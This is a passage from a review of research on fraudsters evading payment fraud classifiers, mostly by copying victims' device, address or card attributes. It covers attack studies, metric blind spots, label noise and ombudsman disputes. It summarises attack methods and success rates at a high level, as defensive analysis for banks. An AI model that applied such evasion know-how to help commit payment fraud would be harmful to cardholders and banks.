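Doytshman and colleagues let the attacker change only the amount, the product category and the time, so the scores measure how well a customer's habits hide a fraud, but not whose device or address is easiest to copy. The 6,405 customers were only about 1% of the platform's total. The selection excluded people with short histories, who were the least protected group in the Banksealer tests.

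### How far staged frauds resemble real ones

In the 2020 study, the researchers created the training and validation frauds with the same recipe, which favoured high validation recall. The random forest's 96.2% recall shows how well it recognised frauds made that way. The attack used a different recipe, and any unfamiliar kind of fraud would cause some of the gap between high recall and high evasion, even without a clever attacker.

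The two Italian studies also share a research group, and their payments are from 2012 to 2015. Both datasets in the 2020 study came from one bank, so it didn't test whether a surrogate built from one bank's data works against another bank's classifier. Carminati and colleagues say they may have underestimated real defences, because banks have more training data and retrain their models regularly. The data didn't describe the device, so copying the victim's identity in these tests meant copying only her network address, network and session.

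Real fraudsters may also work less methodically than staged ones. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a model of payment behaviour and examines 2,880 labelled payment histories, some from people trying to get past risk controls. In one cluster, made up mostly of such attempts, 95.6% of the changes that followed a response from the system were retries at the same merchant, typically within five minutes. In one example, the payer switches cards after the first rejection and both card and device after the second, but keeps the same IP address. The third attempt succeeds two minutes after the first. This is closer to trial and error than to the careful optimisation in the Italian tests, and the payer discards suspicious attributes instead of copying a particular victim's.

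### Later tests and other data

The Milan group returned to the subject in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023). Most of the data again came from an Italian bank between 2012 and 2015, but one set of 627 transfers included real frauds. The simulated attacker lowered each amount until his surrogate model accepted the payment, then stole more as the bank retrained its model on frauds it had mistaken for genuine payments. When he had limited knowledge of the system and the bank had no special defence, the detectors caught between 55% and 91% of attacks. He still stole an average of about €42,000 to €388,000, depending on the settings, because some attacks ran for up to two months. The researchers then tested a defence that trains the detector on artificial frauds.

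Other groups have attacked systems in commercial use. Cartella (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, got 13.6% of altered frauds past a production system. Doytshman and colleagues cite a 2019 test by Guo, Li and colleagues in which altered inputs cut the precision of the shopping platform Taobao's fraud detector from nearly 90% to as low as 20%.

The largest test on real frauds comes from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Their classifier's recall was 58% at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 96.2% for the Italian random forest, though the two used different data and alarm thresholds.

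Their attacker can change a fraud's network details, location, time, amount and card. Each change uses a set number of points, which the researchers chose after interviewing fraud experts. Changing network details uses 3 points and location 4, because a VPN can change them easily. A new card number uses 33, and a completely different card 49. For each fraud, the researchers generated 500 random combinations of changes within a points limit and counted a success if any of them went undetected.

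The attack succeeded for 20% to 80% of frauds, with the rate rising as the attacker's budget grew. The rate jumped once the budget allowed a new card, because switching cards resets the payment counts linked to the card. Switching cards resembles the behaviour in the Antom example more than it resembles identity spoofing.

The 80% also overstates a thief's likely success, since someone who tried hundreds of versions of a payment would probably lose use of the card long before finding one that worked. However, Melo and colleagues drew the new network details and locations at random from the dataset, without matching them to the cardholder. Their test therefore resembles the control that uses a random customer's values, and a thief with the cardholder's own details might have needed far fewer attempts.

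## What do attacks computed on public datasets add?

Most published attacks on fraud classifiers use a computer search to find the change to a fraudulent transaction that most lowers its fraud score, rather than copying a customer. If the victim pays from an old laptop, a spoofer imitates that laptop. A search might instead find that the score falls furthest when the record shows a tablet, a rare email provider and an amount of €61.37, even if none of the bank's customers has ever paid that way.

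Let *x* be the fraudulent transaction, *s* the classifier's score and *A* the set of altered versions that the tester allows. The search looks for

the lowest *s*(*x′*) among all *x′* in *A*.

A spoofer tries one version, *x\**, which has the victim's identity attributes and the original payload. If *A* includes *x\** and the search finds the minimum of *s* over *A*, that minimum can't be higher than *s*(*x\**), so a classifier that withstands the search also withstands *x\**. In practice, *A* often leaves out the victim's values, and the search may miss the minimum.

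Banks rarely publish the data that a paired test needs, so much of the academic work relies on two public datasets.

### The public data

The first dataset, IEEE-CIS, comes from a 2019 competition on the data-science site Kaggle. According to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), it contains 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, with 392 inputs for each. Some inputs have understandable names, such as card type, email domain and device type. These are broad identity attributes that many people share, so a thief can match a victim's email domain much more easily than use her email address. Other inputs are internal risk features that outsiders can't interpret.

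The second dataset contains 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. To protect confidentiality, the publishers replaced every input except the time and the amount with 28 anonymised components, V1 to V28. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which makes each new column a weighted sum of the original ones.

Suppose a bank had only two inputs: *d*, which is 1 for a new device and 0 for a familiar one, and *a*, the amount in thousands of euros. PCA might combine them like this:

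V1 = 0.6*d* + 0.8*a*

V2 = 0.8*d* − 0.6*a*

A seemingly modest attack that lowers V1 by 0.6 and leaves V2 unchanged would reduce the amount by €480 and *d* from 1 to 0.64. That means a device that is 64% new, which no thief could present. A tester who knows the weights, as in this example, can spot the problem. The real weights are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a change to V1 represents a copied device, a smaller theft or something impossible.

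### Barring some changes and pricing others

Cartella and five colleagues at Sony, whose attack got 6 of 44 altered frauds past a production system, tried early on to exclude impossible transactions. They let the attacker change only fields a user can edit. Fields the system fills in, such as the total a customer has borrowed, had to stay the same.

Their detailed results come from a German dataset of 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them rejected. The rejected applications stand in for frauds, and the attacker tries to get them accepted. The attacker has the training data and can change 16 of the 20 fields, but not the applicant's age, credit history, guarantors, or sex and personal status.

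As a baseline, the researchers ran three standard attack methods unmodified. All three failed completely because they stopped once the score fell below 0.5, but the classifier rejected any application that scored above 0.192. When the researchers supplied the real threshold, each method succeeded every time, though 87% of the values one method produced were invalid, such as a yes-or-no field set to neither. Success stayed at 100% when the researchers enforced valid values and then barred changes to the four fields.

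The researchers report similar results for IEEE-CIS without giving figures. Their production test is a better guide to a real attack, but it included only 44 attempts. Six succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 27% for the success rate.

Preventing an attack from changing certain fields rules out some impossible transactions, but it can also rule out part of what a spoofer does. For example, copying an address changes some of the inputs the bank computes, so a test that holds all of those inputs fixed misses much of the effect.

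*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) sets a price for each change an attacker makes and values each fraud at the transaction amount. The attacker can change three fields in the IEEE-CIS dataset.

| Field | Assumed cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | Software can change it with little effort |
| Email domain | $0.20 | The attacker has to register a new address |
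| Card type | $20 | The attacker has to buy another card, at darknet prices of the time |

The attacker doesn't know how the classifier works, but he can submit trial transactions and read their exact scores, which a bank wouldn't normally reveal. Averaged over three models, his success rate was 45% with a budget of $10 and 57% with $30. He can't buy another card with $10, so the 45% comes from changes that cost at most 30 cents.

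The study also reports a 68% success rate with an unlimited budget, which is hard to explain because all three changes together cost only $20.30. Wider versions of the same search reached 56% to 57% without a budget limit, about the same as with $30.

The average profit from a successful attack was roughly $10 to $125, depending on the model. Nearly every attack on a neural network succeeded. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was also the least accurate, at 62%.

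Before the attack, the models' average accuracy was 75.5%. On the raw data, a model that flagged nothing would reach 96.5%, so the researchers probably balanced the two classes. The success rates therefore don't carry over directly to a bank that flags 1% of its payments. When the researchers removed the three fields, accuracy fell to 68.5%, so the fields help detect fraud.

These attacks don't copy a victim. The search picks whichever device type and email domain lower the fraud score, even though the victim's own might raise it. When the simulated attacker buys another card, only the card type changes in the input. A real bank would see a different card with a different history.

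### Learning from declined payments

A thief can't normally see his fraud score, but he does find out whether a payment goes through. The attacker in *FRAUD-RLA*, published in February 2025, needs no transaction data at the start. He learns only from whether the bank accepts each payment, and adjusts the next one accordingly. He can set some inputs, knows others but can't change them, and can't see the rest, such as the payment history.

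The baseline is a simple form of mimicry in which the attacker studies a sample of genuine transactions and fills in the inputs he controls with typical values. He imitates customers in general, not a particular victim. The table shows the share of frauds that the classifier accepted in the European dataset. The figures for the learned attack are averages over its first 4,000 attempts.

| Inputs out of the attacker's control | Random forest, learned attack | Random forest, mimicry | Neural network, learned attack | Neural network, mimicry |
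|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| 25% hidden | 90% | 91% | 94% | 58% |
| 50% hidden | 89% | 71% | 95% | 41% |
| 50% hidden, 25% fixed | 64% | 34% | 96% | 26% |

Mimicry did slightly better than the learned attack when the attacker controlled every input, but much worse when he controlled few. The researchers had to choose at random which inputs to fix and which to hide, because the components have no known meaning. The results therefore can't show how well a thief would do with the victim's device but without her payment history.

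The researchers also used simulated transactions whose inputs keep their meaning. In one of these tests, the attacker controlled none of the inputs computed from the customer's or the payment terminal's history. The learned attack got 28% of its frauds past a random forest, and mimicry got 26%. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so neither attack gained much. But a neural network with almost the same recall accepted 97% of the learned attack's payments.

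The attacker's success rate counts small and large accepted payments equally, so it can be high even when he steals very little. He also needs a lot of cards, because the bank may block the card each time a payment is declined. When he controlled every input in the simulated data, the random forest accepted only 15% of his first 300 payments and declined about 255.

### Attacks that transfer to another model

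A thief who builds a surrogate model needs his attack to work on the bank's model too. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on the European dataset in *Foe for Fraud*. Their attacker knows everything about a logistic regression model and shifts every input by the same amount, each in the direction that makes the payment look more genuine.

The attack lowered the model's recall from 92% to 56% with shifts of 2.2, and larger shifts didn't lower it further. Accuracy stayed at 99%. Of the 36 altered frauds that passed the logistic regression, 34 also passed a random forest trained on the same data. That forest had caught 95% of the original frauds.

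The attacks transferred far more often here than in the Italian tests, where only 16% of the frauds that fooled a neural network also fooled a random forest. The size of the changes may explain part of the difference. In one example from Fok and colleagues, all 28 components move by about 2.2, including one that started almost at zero, and the amount drops from 19.73 to 17.53. Each component combines many of the original inputs, so moving all 28 probably changes nearly everything on record about the payment. The researchers suggest that even larger shifts might make the frauds unrealistic and easier to detect as anomalies.

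Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network on the same dataset with much smaller shifts, of at most 0.1 standard deviations. No decision changed, although the model became slightly worse at ranking frauds. Their test sample contained only about ten frauds, so the result is very uncertain.

### How many of these attacks are realistic?

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data and checks which practical limits each study took into account. Only five of the studies focus on finance.

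| What the study took into account | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Any rule about valid data | 44 |
| Permitted values and data types | 38 |
| Fields that the attacker can't change | 33 |
| Relations between fields, such as a total and its parts | 28 |
| All three of these kinds of rule | 13 |
| Whether the result would look plausible to a person | 11 |
| Whether the attack also works on another model | 15 |

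Only about a quarter of the studies applied all three kinds of rule. Even attacks that follow all three may be unrealistic for payments, because they can require a device or connection that the thief doesn't have. The reviewers found only one study that measured success by how much money a bank lost, although Kireev and colleagues calculated the attacker's profit.

Researchers disagree about whether an altered transaction needs to look plausible. Cartella and colleagues steer their attack away from fields that staff are likely to check. Kireev and colleagues argue that a change can be obvious and still be a threat if it is feasible and affordable. *FRAUD-RLA* also dismisses the requirement, because investigators see only the most suspicious payments. That argument is strong for payments that score well below the alarm threshold, but weaker if a customer later disputes the payment and someone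 examines it.

Zeng and colleagues ran the same attack on the same kind of neural network under different rules to measure how much the rules matter. They used IEEE-CIS and a set of peer-to-peer loans. Their main metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which measures how well a model ranks frauds above genuine transactions. A random ranking of IEEE-CIS would score about 0.035. The counts below are averages over three runs and include a changed decision only if the altered record was valid.

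| Rules for the attacker | PR-AUC, IEEE-CIS | Valid changed decisions, IEEE-CIS | Valid changed decisions, loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.433 | – | – |
| No rules | 0.075 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Repair key fields during the attack | 0.079 | 93.7 | 2,071 |
| Repair them, and change only fields within the attacker's control | 0.412 | 4.3 | 2,832.3 |

With no rules, the attack almost destroyed the model's ranking of IEEE-CIS transactions but produced no valid records. When the attack repaired its records as it went, it changed the model's decisions with valid records on about 94 of roughly 11,800 test transactions. Restricting it to fields that an attacker can control reduced that number to about four.

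On the loan data, the same restriction raised the number of decisions changed through valid edits. The attack changed roughly 2,830 decisions with or without the restriction, but the restriction stopped it from making invalid edits. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with the fields the model relies on.

The reassuring figure of 4.3 is weak evidence about spoofing, because the attack can move each input by at most 0.1. Device type isn't a number, so the software gives each type its own column, with a 1 for the actual type and 0 for the others. The attack can lower "mobile" to 0.9 and raise "desktop" to 0.1, but the repair step then turns the record back into "mobile". With these settings, it seems a category can never change, so the attacker couldn't replace his own device type with the victim's.

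### Worst case or exaggeration?

These tests can be read as an upper limit on a spoofer's success rate only if the search can reach everything that a spoofer can copy. An attacker who searches freely and can read exact scores should then do at least as well as one who copies a customer. In the test by Kireev and colleagues, the attacker could choose the victim's device type but not her network address or payment history, so a spoofer on her home network might do better. Searches can also miss the best attack, as in *FRAUD-RLA*, where mimicry beat the learned attack by 99% to 91%.

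Alternatively, the tests may exaggerate the danger by allowing transactions that no one could make. The invalid records on IEEE-CIS, the card that changes type but keeps its history, and the unlimited trial transactions all support this reading.

A single test can have both problems if it gives the attacker too much freedom with some fields and too little with others, so the success rates aren't a reliable upper or lower limit for identity spoofing. They do show that easy changes to broad identity categories can strongly affect some models. That is a good reason for a bank to run a paired test on its own data, where it can use the victim's real values.

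### Models pretrained on transactions

The classifiers in these tests learned from a single dataset. Some payment firms now pretrain a large model on many transaction histories and adapt it to a particular task. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, the pretrained model using a quarter of the training labels outperformed a model trained from scratch using all of them.

Dyrmishi and colleagues noted in 2025 that research on attacks against tabular models had overlooked pretraining. No one seems to have published an attack test of a large pretrained transaction model by early December 2026, though such a test may exist. Antom's analysis of people trying to get past risk controls, described earlier, does not test whether an altered fraudulent transaction gets through.

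*Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a pretrained model that is also trained on deliberately altered transactions to keep its fraud score stable when someone changes the amount, the time or the wording of the payment description. These changes concern the payload and the customer's behaviour, so training on them may not help against a copied device or network address.

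## Why do accuracy, recall and AUC fail to reveal it?

Banks normally judge a fraud classifier on held-out data, meaning past payments that they kept out of its training. Some of the frauds in that data may be spoofed, but recall averages them together with all the others:

*R* = (1 − *q*) × *R*₀ + *q* × *R*ₛ

Here *R* is overall recall, *q* is the share of test frauds that are spoofed, *R*₀ is recall on ordinary frauds and *R*ₛ is recall on spoofed ones. When *q* is small, *R* hardly depends on *R*ₛ.

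Suppose that 5% of frauds are spoofed and overall recall is 91%. Recall on the spoofed frauds, *R*ₛ, could then be anything from 0% to 100%. The classifier might catch none of the spoofed frauds and 95.8% of the ordinary ones, or all of the spoofed frauds and 90.5% of the ordinary ones. An overall recall of 91% would rule out a classifier that misses every spoofed fraud only if more than 9% of frauds were spoofed.

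### Two classifiers with the same results

In this invented example, a bank tests two models on 100,000 transactions. There are 500 frauds, of which 25 are spoofed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frauds caught | 450 of 475 (94.7%) | 433 of 475 (91.2%) |
| Spoofed frauds caught | 5 of 25 (20%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Recall on all frauds | 455 of 500 (91%) | 455 of 500 (91%) |
| False alarms | 500 | 500 |
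| Accuracy | 99.46% | 99.46% |

The two models have the same confusion matrix, so their precision and F1 are also the same. Suppose copying becomes more common and 300 of the 500 frauds are spoofed, while each model's catch rate for each kind of fraud stays the same.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on all frauds | 50% | 89% |
| Frauds missed | About 250 | About 54 |
| Accuracy | 99.25% | 99.45% |

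Model A is the better choice only when fewer than 5% of frauds are spoofed, and even with no spoofing its recall is just 3.6 percentage points higher than model B's. With 60% spoofed, model B leads by 39 points. A bank that doesn't know *q* therefore risks much more by choosing A than by choosing B.

Chance makes the difference harder to see. With 500 frauds, a recall of 91% has a 95% interval of about 88% to 93%. If a fault cut model B's recall on spoofed frauds from 88% to 20%, its overall recall would drop to 87.6%, barely outside that interval. If only 1% of the frauds were spoofed, probably nobody would notice the drop of 0.7 points.

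AUC splits in the same way, because one in twenty of the fraud-and-genuine pairs that it compares contains a spoofed fraud:

AUC = (1 − *q*) × AUC₀ + *q* × AUCₛ,

where AUC₀ uses only the ordinary frauds and AUCₛ only the spoofed ones. If model A has an AUC₀ of 0.99 and an AUCₛ of 0.60, and model B has 0.97 and 0.98, both get an overall AUC of 0.9705. With 60% of frauds spoofed, A would fall to 0.756 and B would rise to 0.976.

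Even a high AUCₛ wouldn't prove that the classifier catches spoofed frauds, because AUC ignores the alarm threshold. If every spoofed fraud scored higher than 97% of genuine payments, AUCₛ would be 0.97, but about 3,000 genuine payments would still score above each fraud. The bank in the example flags only 955 payments, so it would miss all of these frauds. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of interference with a surgical robot, uses AUC to compare detectors but warns that AUC "is not a deployment figure", because a few clean readings with very high scores hardly affect it but determine where the threshold has to be.

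### Do such pairs of models exist?

Models that look equally good on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere seem to be common. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models repeatedly while changing only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that fixes the starting point of training. Held-out performance stayed the same, but results on specially designed tests varied between versions. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, but they didn't study fraud.

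*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is closer to fraud detection because it uses tabular data, such as records for predicting whether offenders will be arrested again. The paper studies sets of models with close to the best achievable accuracy, and finds that an attack that defeats one model can leave another in the same set accurate.

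A third test, in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014), compared eight spam filters trained using two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes. All eight performed very similarly on ordinary spam, so a designer who looked only at those results could have picked any of them. The test then simulated a spammer who knows the filter and adds or disguises a limited number of words. The filters deteriorated at very different rates, and one, a logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary, clearly held up best. But every filter failed completely once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words.

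### Rarity hides missed frauds from accuracy

The usual metrics fail to reveal spoofing for four separate reasons, and fixing one often does nothing about the others. The simplest reason is that spoofed frauds are rare. If Model A missed all 25 spoofed frauds instead of 20, its accuracy would fall by only 0.005 percentage points. In the Italian test, accuracy stayed at 99% while recall fell from 91% to 45%.

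Recall avoids this problem because it is calculated only from fraudulent payments. A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, also avoids it. Zeng and colleagues prefer the area under that curve for this reason.

But the precision-recall curve still mixes ordinary and spoofed frauds, just as recall does. A common way to calculate the area under it is to average the precision at each fraud's rank. The 25 spoofed frauds account for only 25 of the 500 values in that average, so a classifier that ranks all of them near the bottom can still score well.

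### The test data describes past attackers

Cross-validation is a standard way to make fuller use of limited data. The bank divides its past payments into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. Biggio and colleagues point out that this assumes future data will follow the same distribution as past data, and an adaptive attacker has good reason to change that distribution. In the two-model example, each part would contain about five spoofed frauds, so cross-validation would give a steadier estimate of recall but would still assume that 5% of frauds are spoofed.

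A time-based split trains the classifier on earlier payments and tests it on later ones. It can reveal a change that has already begun, such as a rise in the spoofed share from 2% in the training months to 5% in the test month, but not a rise to 60% the month after. In the spam test, Biggio and colleagues trained on the first 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000, and the eight filters still looked alike until the simulated attack.

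Biggio and colleagues model an attack by treating malicious data as a mixture of samples that the attacker has manipulated and samples that he hasn't. The recall formula at the start of this section follows from that mixture, with *q* as the manipulated share. Their most relevant example is a security system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. The system combines the similarity scores from the two checks to decide whether the person is who he claims to be.

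The data came from 517 people. Matching each person against the other 516 gave 266,772 ordinary impostor attempts, in which someone presents their own face and finger under another person's name. At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, the system accepts 0.1% of these attempts. The researchers then simulated deliberate copying by replacing one of the impostor's two scores with the victim's genuine score.

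| Impostor presents | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| His own face and finger | 0.1% |
| A perfect copy of the victim's face, his own finger | 10% |
| A perfect copy of the victim's fingerprint, his own face | About 70% |

This is similar in design to the paired spoofing test for payments. Designers of systems that check two traits commonly expected that an impostor would have to copy both, but copying one was often enough. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect copies is pessimistic. A rubber fingerprint would probably score lower than a real one.

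Overall figures could easily have concealed the weakness. If 1% of the impostors in a test had copied fingerprints, the system would have rejected 99.2% of all impostors, only slightly less than the 99.9% when nobody copied anything.

The random forest's 96.2% recall in the 2020 Italian study likewise gave little hint that about 60% of an attacker's payments would get through.

### The copied attributes can also decide the label

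A spoofed fraud that gets past the classifier counts as a miss only if the bank later finds out that it was a fraud. Let *d* be the share of missed spoofed frauds that eventually get a fraud label, and assume that the bank confirms every one that the classifier flags. The measured recall on spoofed frauds is then

*R*ₛ / (*R*ₛ + (1 − *R*ₛ) × *d*).

Suppose model A is in use and catches 20 of 100 spoofed frauds. If a quarter of the 80 it misses get a fraud label, the bank knows of 40 spoofed frauds and thinks it caught half of them. If none of the 80 do, measured recall on spoofed frauds is 100%.

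The 60 unlabelled frauds also count as genuine payments that model A correctly let through. If the bank tests model B on the same data, B will flag about 53 of those 60, and the bank will record them as false alarms. A model that misses the same frauds as model A will therefore score better on these labels than one that catches them.

Disputes are the main way to correct these labels, but banks use identity attributes to decide disputes too. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5912853*, a British decision from late 2025, Mrs F denied making a series of card payments. Santander refused a refund because the approvals for most of them came from the banking app on her registered device, at her usual IP address. One-time codes sent to her phone number had confirmed some of the others. The ombudsman accepted that someone could have controlled her phone remotely but found no sign of it, and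 sided with the bank on the balance of probabilities.

In another British case, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4660689*, Miss G reported fraud about two weeks after opening an account with Lloyds. The bank refunded some payments but declined to refund others, partly because they came from the same IP address as her activity in the banking app.

A bank can refuse a refund without establishing who made the payment. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank not required to reimburse transactions confirmed by one-time codes* (2026), a New Zealand couple disputed payments that came from the wife's usual IP address. The scheme concluded that she had either entered the codes herself or disclosed them to someone else, and that the bank owed her nothing in either case. If a bank labels every payment it declines to refund as genuine, its test data will include frauds committed with disclosed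 codes under that label.

All three banks may have been right, since some customers deny payments they made. Nobody outside the banks can tell whether the decisions were correct, and each bank's classifier is trained on its decision either way.

Researchers sometimes overlook the possibility that an accepted fraud is never discovered. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes how a bank never learns whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent, but assumes that the bank eventually learns this about the payments it accepted. That assumption is reasonable for a stolen card number used from a stranger's laptop, but much less so for a payment from the customer's own phone.

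Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, draw on experience at the travel site Booking.com and expect labels to be wrong in both directions. Investigators may overlook well-hidden fraud, and transactions that are blocked automatically are only suspected fraud. According to *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023), fraudsters who try out different attributes may also abandon accounts that look fraudulent but never do anything that would justify action, and the firm may then label those accounts as legitimate.

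### Can a bank check its labels?

Tax and colleagues describe one remedy, a control group of randomly chosen transactions that the firm always approves. The firm can then see how payments the classifier would have blocked turn out, but it has to let some frauds through on purpose. Spoofed frauds mostly pass anyway, so a control group adds little information about them.

A random audit of approved payments fits the problem better. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that a bank can't know the current risk of its automatic approvals without such evidence and an assumption about how fraud changes over time. The proof uses two hypothetical worlds with the same data up to today. The approved payments still awaiting a label are all genuine in one world and all fraudulent in the other, so the bank can't work out from that data which world it is in.

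Audits take a lot of staff time. Deng simulated them on the IEEE-CIS data, assuming that fraud doesn't change over time. The method allowed automatic decisions on 84.4% of transactions. Counting both audits and uncertain cases, analysts had to review 24.1% of all transactions, while the Italian bank could review about 1%.

Spoofed frauds are also hard to find through random audits. Model A misses 20 of them among roughly 99,000 approved payments, so a random sample of 1,000 approved payments has only about a one-in-five chance of including one. Even if it does, the auditor has to phone the customer to identify the fraud, because the spoofed device and address would support the wrong label.

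Wrong labels in the training data can also change which model is best. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings for a network intrusion detector that learns from traffic it assumes to be normal. One setting was slightly better on clean data but did worse than the other once about 1% of the training data was malicious. The other's performance hardly changed until that share passed 30%. However, an attacker planted the samples in that test. The 20 spoofed frauds that model A misses would be only 0.02% of the bank's data, so their effect on training is probably much smaller.

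### Fraudsters move to whatever works

The spoofed share of fraud depends partly on which classifier the bank chooses. Model A stops 95% of ordinary frauds but only 20% of spoofed ones, so fraudsters who compare the two methods will switch to spoofing.

Suppose that fraudsters notice which frauds succeed and choose their methods the next month in proportion to those successes. In the first month, 25 ordinary and 20 spoofed frauds get past model A. Spoofing accounts for 44% of the successes and therefore for 44% of the next month's frauds. If the total stays at 500 a month and the bank doesn't retrain, the figures develop like this:

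| Month | Spoofed share with model A | Recall of model A | Spoofed share with model B | Recall of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91% | 5% | 91% |
| 2 | 44% | 62% | 7% | 91% |
| 3 | 92% | 26% | 9% | 91% |

Real fraudsters probably adapt more slowly, because copying costs money and many of them can't do it. Tax and colleagues describe the same tendency at online businesses, where fraudsters gradually shift toward methods that go undetected. They also say that researchers have limited insight into how fraudsters respond.

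A bank may be slow to notice spoofing. Until the labels arrive, it can detect a change in fraud only if the inputs also change. Spoofed payments have familiar devices and addresses, like most genuine ones, so a few hundred extra among 100,000 hardly alter the totals.

Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, tested how much an attacker can learn by trial and error. They trained a linear classifier on each of ten public datasets, including spam, network intrusions and credit data. The simulated attacker knows which inputs the classifier uses and can submit 1,000 trial records, but learns only whether each one passes. They tested two attacks, one that varies records that have passed and one that uses the pass or fail results to build a surrogate model of the classifier.

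| | Cross-validated accuracy | Attack records accepted, variations | Attack records accepted, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten datasets | 89% | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| Credit data | 79% | 98% | 80% |
| Telling people from bots | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Accuracy did not reveal the vulnerability. The classifier with a perfect result was as easy to get past as the others. Decision trees resisted better on some data. A single tree accepted 79% and 42% of the attack records on the credit data, but only 8% and 11% on the spam data. However, a random forest accepted nearly all of the attack records on the same spam data.

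These rates exaggerate the danger for payments because Sethi and colleagues counted a success whenever the classifier accepted a record, even if the record could no longer do harm. For example, most fraud classifiers will accept a slight variation on a genuine €20 phone bill, but no money is stolen.

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by starting from phishing sites that the detector has caught. The researchers trained four kinds of detector, with AUCs between 0.979 and 0.995. For each caught site, they calculated the set of changes that would let it pass with the least effort. They scored a change that takes up to a day at about one unit of effort, and one that takes several weeks at about four.

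The median effort needed to fool each of the four detectors was two units. The best detector ranked 0.5% of pairs wrongly, compared with 2.1% for the worst, but it was typically no harder to fool. The detectors shared a weakness because they all relied on the same easily changed inputs. Three inputs accounted for between 82% and 96% of the changes, depending on the detector. The researchers assigned the effort values themselves, so the result depends on their judgement of what is easy to change.

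### Which remedy helps with which cause?

| Evaluation method | Rarity | Past attackers | Wrong labels | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall or precision-recall curve | Solves it | No help | No help | No help |
| Cross-validation | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Time-based split | No help | Shows changes already in the data | No help | Shows reactions to earlier classifiers |
| Random audits | No help | No help | Help if they go beyond identity attributes | Show it after it happens |
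| Paired spoofing test | Solves it | Covers the attack tested | Helps in part | Covers the attack tested |

Cross-validation still helps reduce random error, which none of the four columns covers. With the time-based split, however, the newest payments have the least complete labels. If the bank waits a month for disputes to arrive, its test is a month out of date.

The paired test only partly helps with labels. The tester knows that every altered payment is a fraud, but the sample still lacks unreported frauds.

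### Is the metric wrong, or only the test data?

A statistician might object that recall is a sound metric and that banks are measuring it on the wrong test data. *R*ₛ is itself a recall, and the evasion rate of a paired test is one minus recall on the altered frauds.

That is largely correct for plain spoofing. Every classifier faces the same altered payments, because the spoofer copies the victim's attributes without regard to the model. The bank can treat those payments as ordinary test data and report *R*₀ and *R*ₛ separately, so it doesn't have to guess *q*. It might not need many examples. With 25 known spoofed frauds, the 95% interval for *R*ₛ runs from about 9% to 39% for model A and from 70% to 96% for model B, which is enough to tell them apart. However, a bank's fraud records seldom show which frauds were spoofed.

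Recall on spoofed frauds still doesn't show why the classifier missed them. In the earlier example with 250 frauds, the 26% recall after copying is hard to interpret without the 80% recall on the same frauds before it. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "contrastive evaluation" for a test that compares matched versions of the same input. They distinguish it from stratified evaluation, which measures performance on a subgroup already in the data, and shifted evaluation, which measures average performance on a changed population.

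Their results also suggest that better data collection wouldn't permanently solve the problem. Two models trained in the same way often failed in different ways, which shouldn't happen if mismatched data were the only cause. A bank that retrains its classifier every day, as in the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, therefore can't assume that last month's *R*ₛ applies to today's version.

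The objection is weaker against an attacker who uses a surrogate model or a search to adapt to the classifier. Each model then faces different altered payments, so the models can't be compared on the same test data. The rules of the attack can also change which model scores best. Zeng and colleagues attacked three kinds of model on the IEEE-CIS data and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. With all altered records included, a neural network scored highest at 0.109 and the tree ensemble XGBoost lowest at 0.037. When they removed the invalid records, XGBoost scored highest at 0.548 and the neural network lowest at 0.432.

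## What makes a classifier harder to spoof, and what does it cost?

In January 2023, fraudsters exploited flaws in a large online payment firm's fraud detection by falsifying their transactions. The firm's loss rate doubled that month. Tan and colleagues, who worked with the firm but don't name it, used those transactions to test a defence called GAMER, which they presented in February 2026. GAMER uses each of the classifier's inputs only some of the time, so a fraudster who puts effort into faking one can't be sure the classifier will use it.

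### A game between the bank and the fraudster

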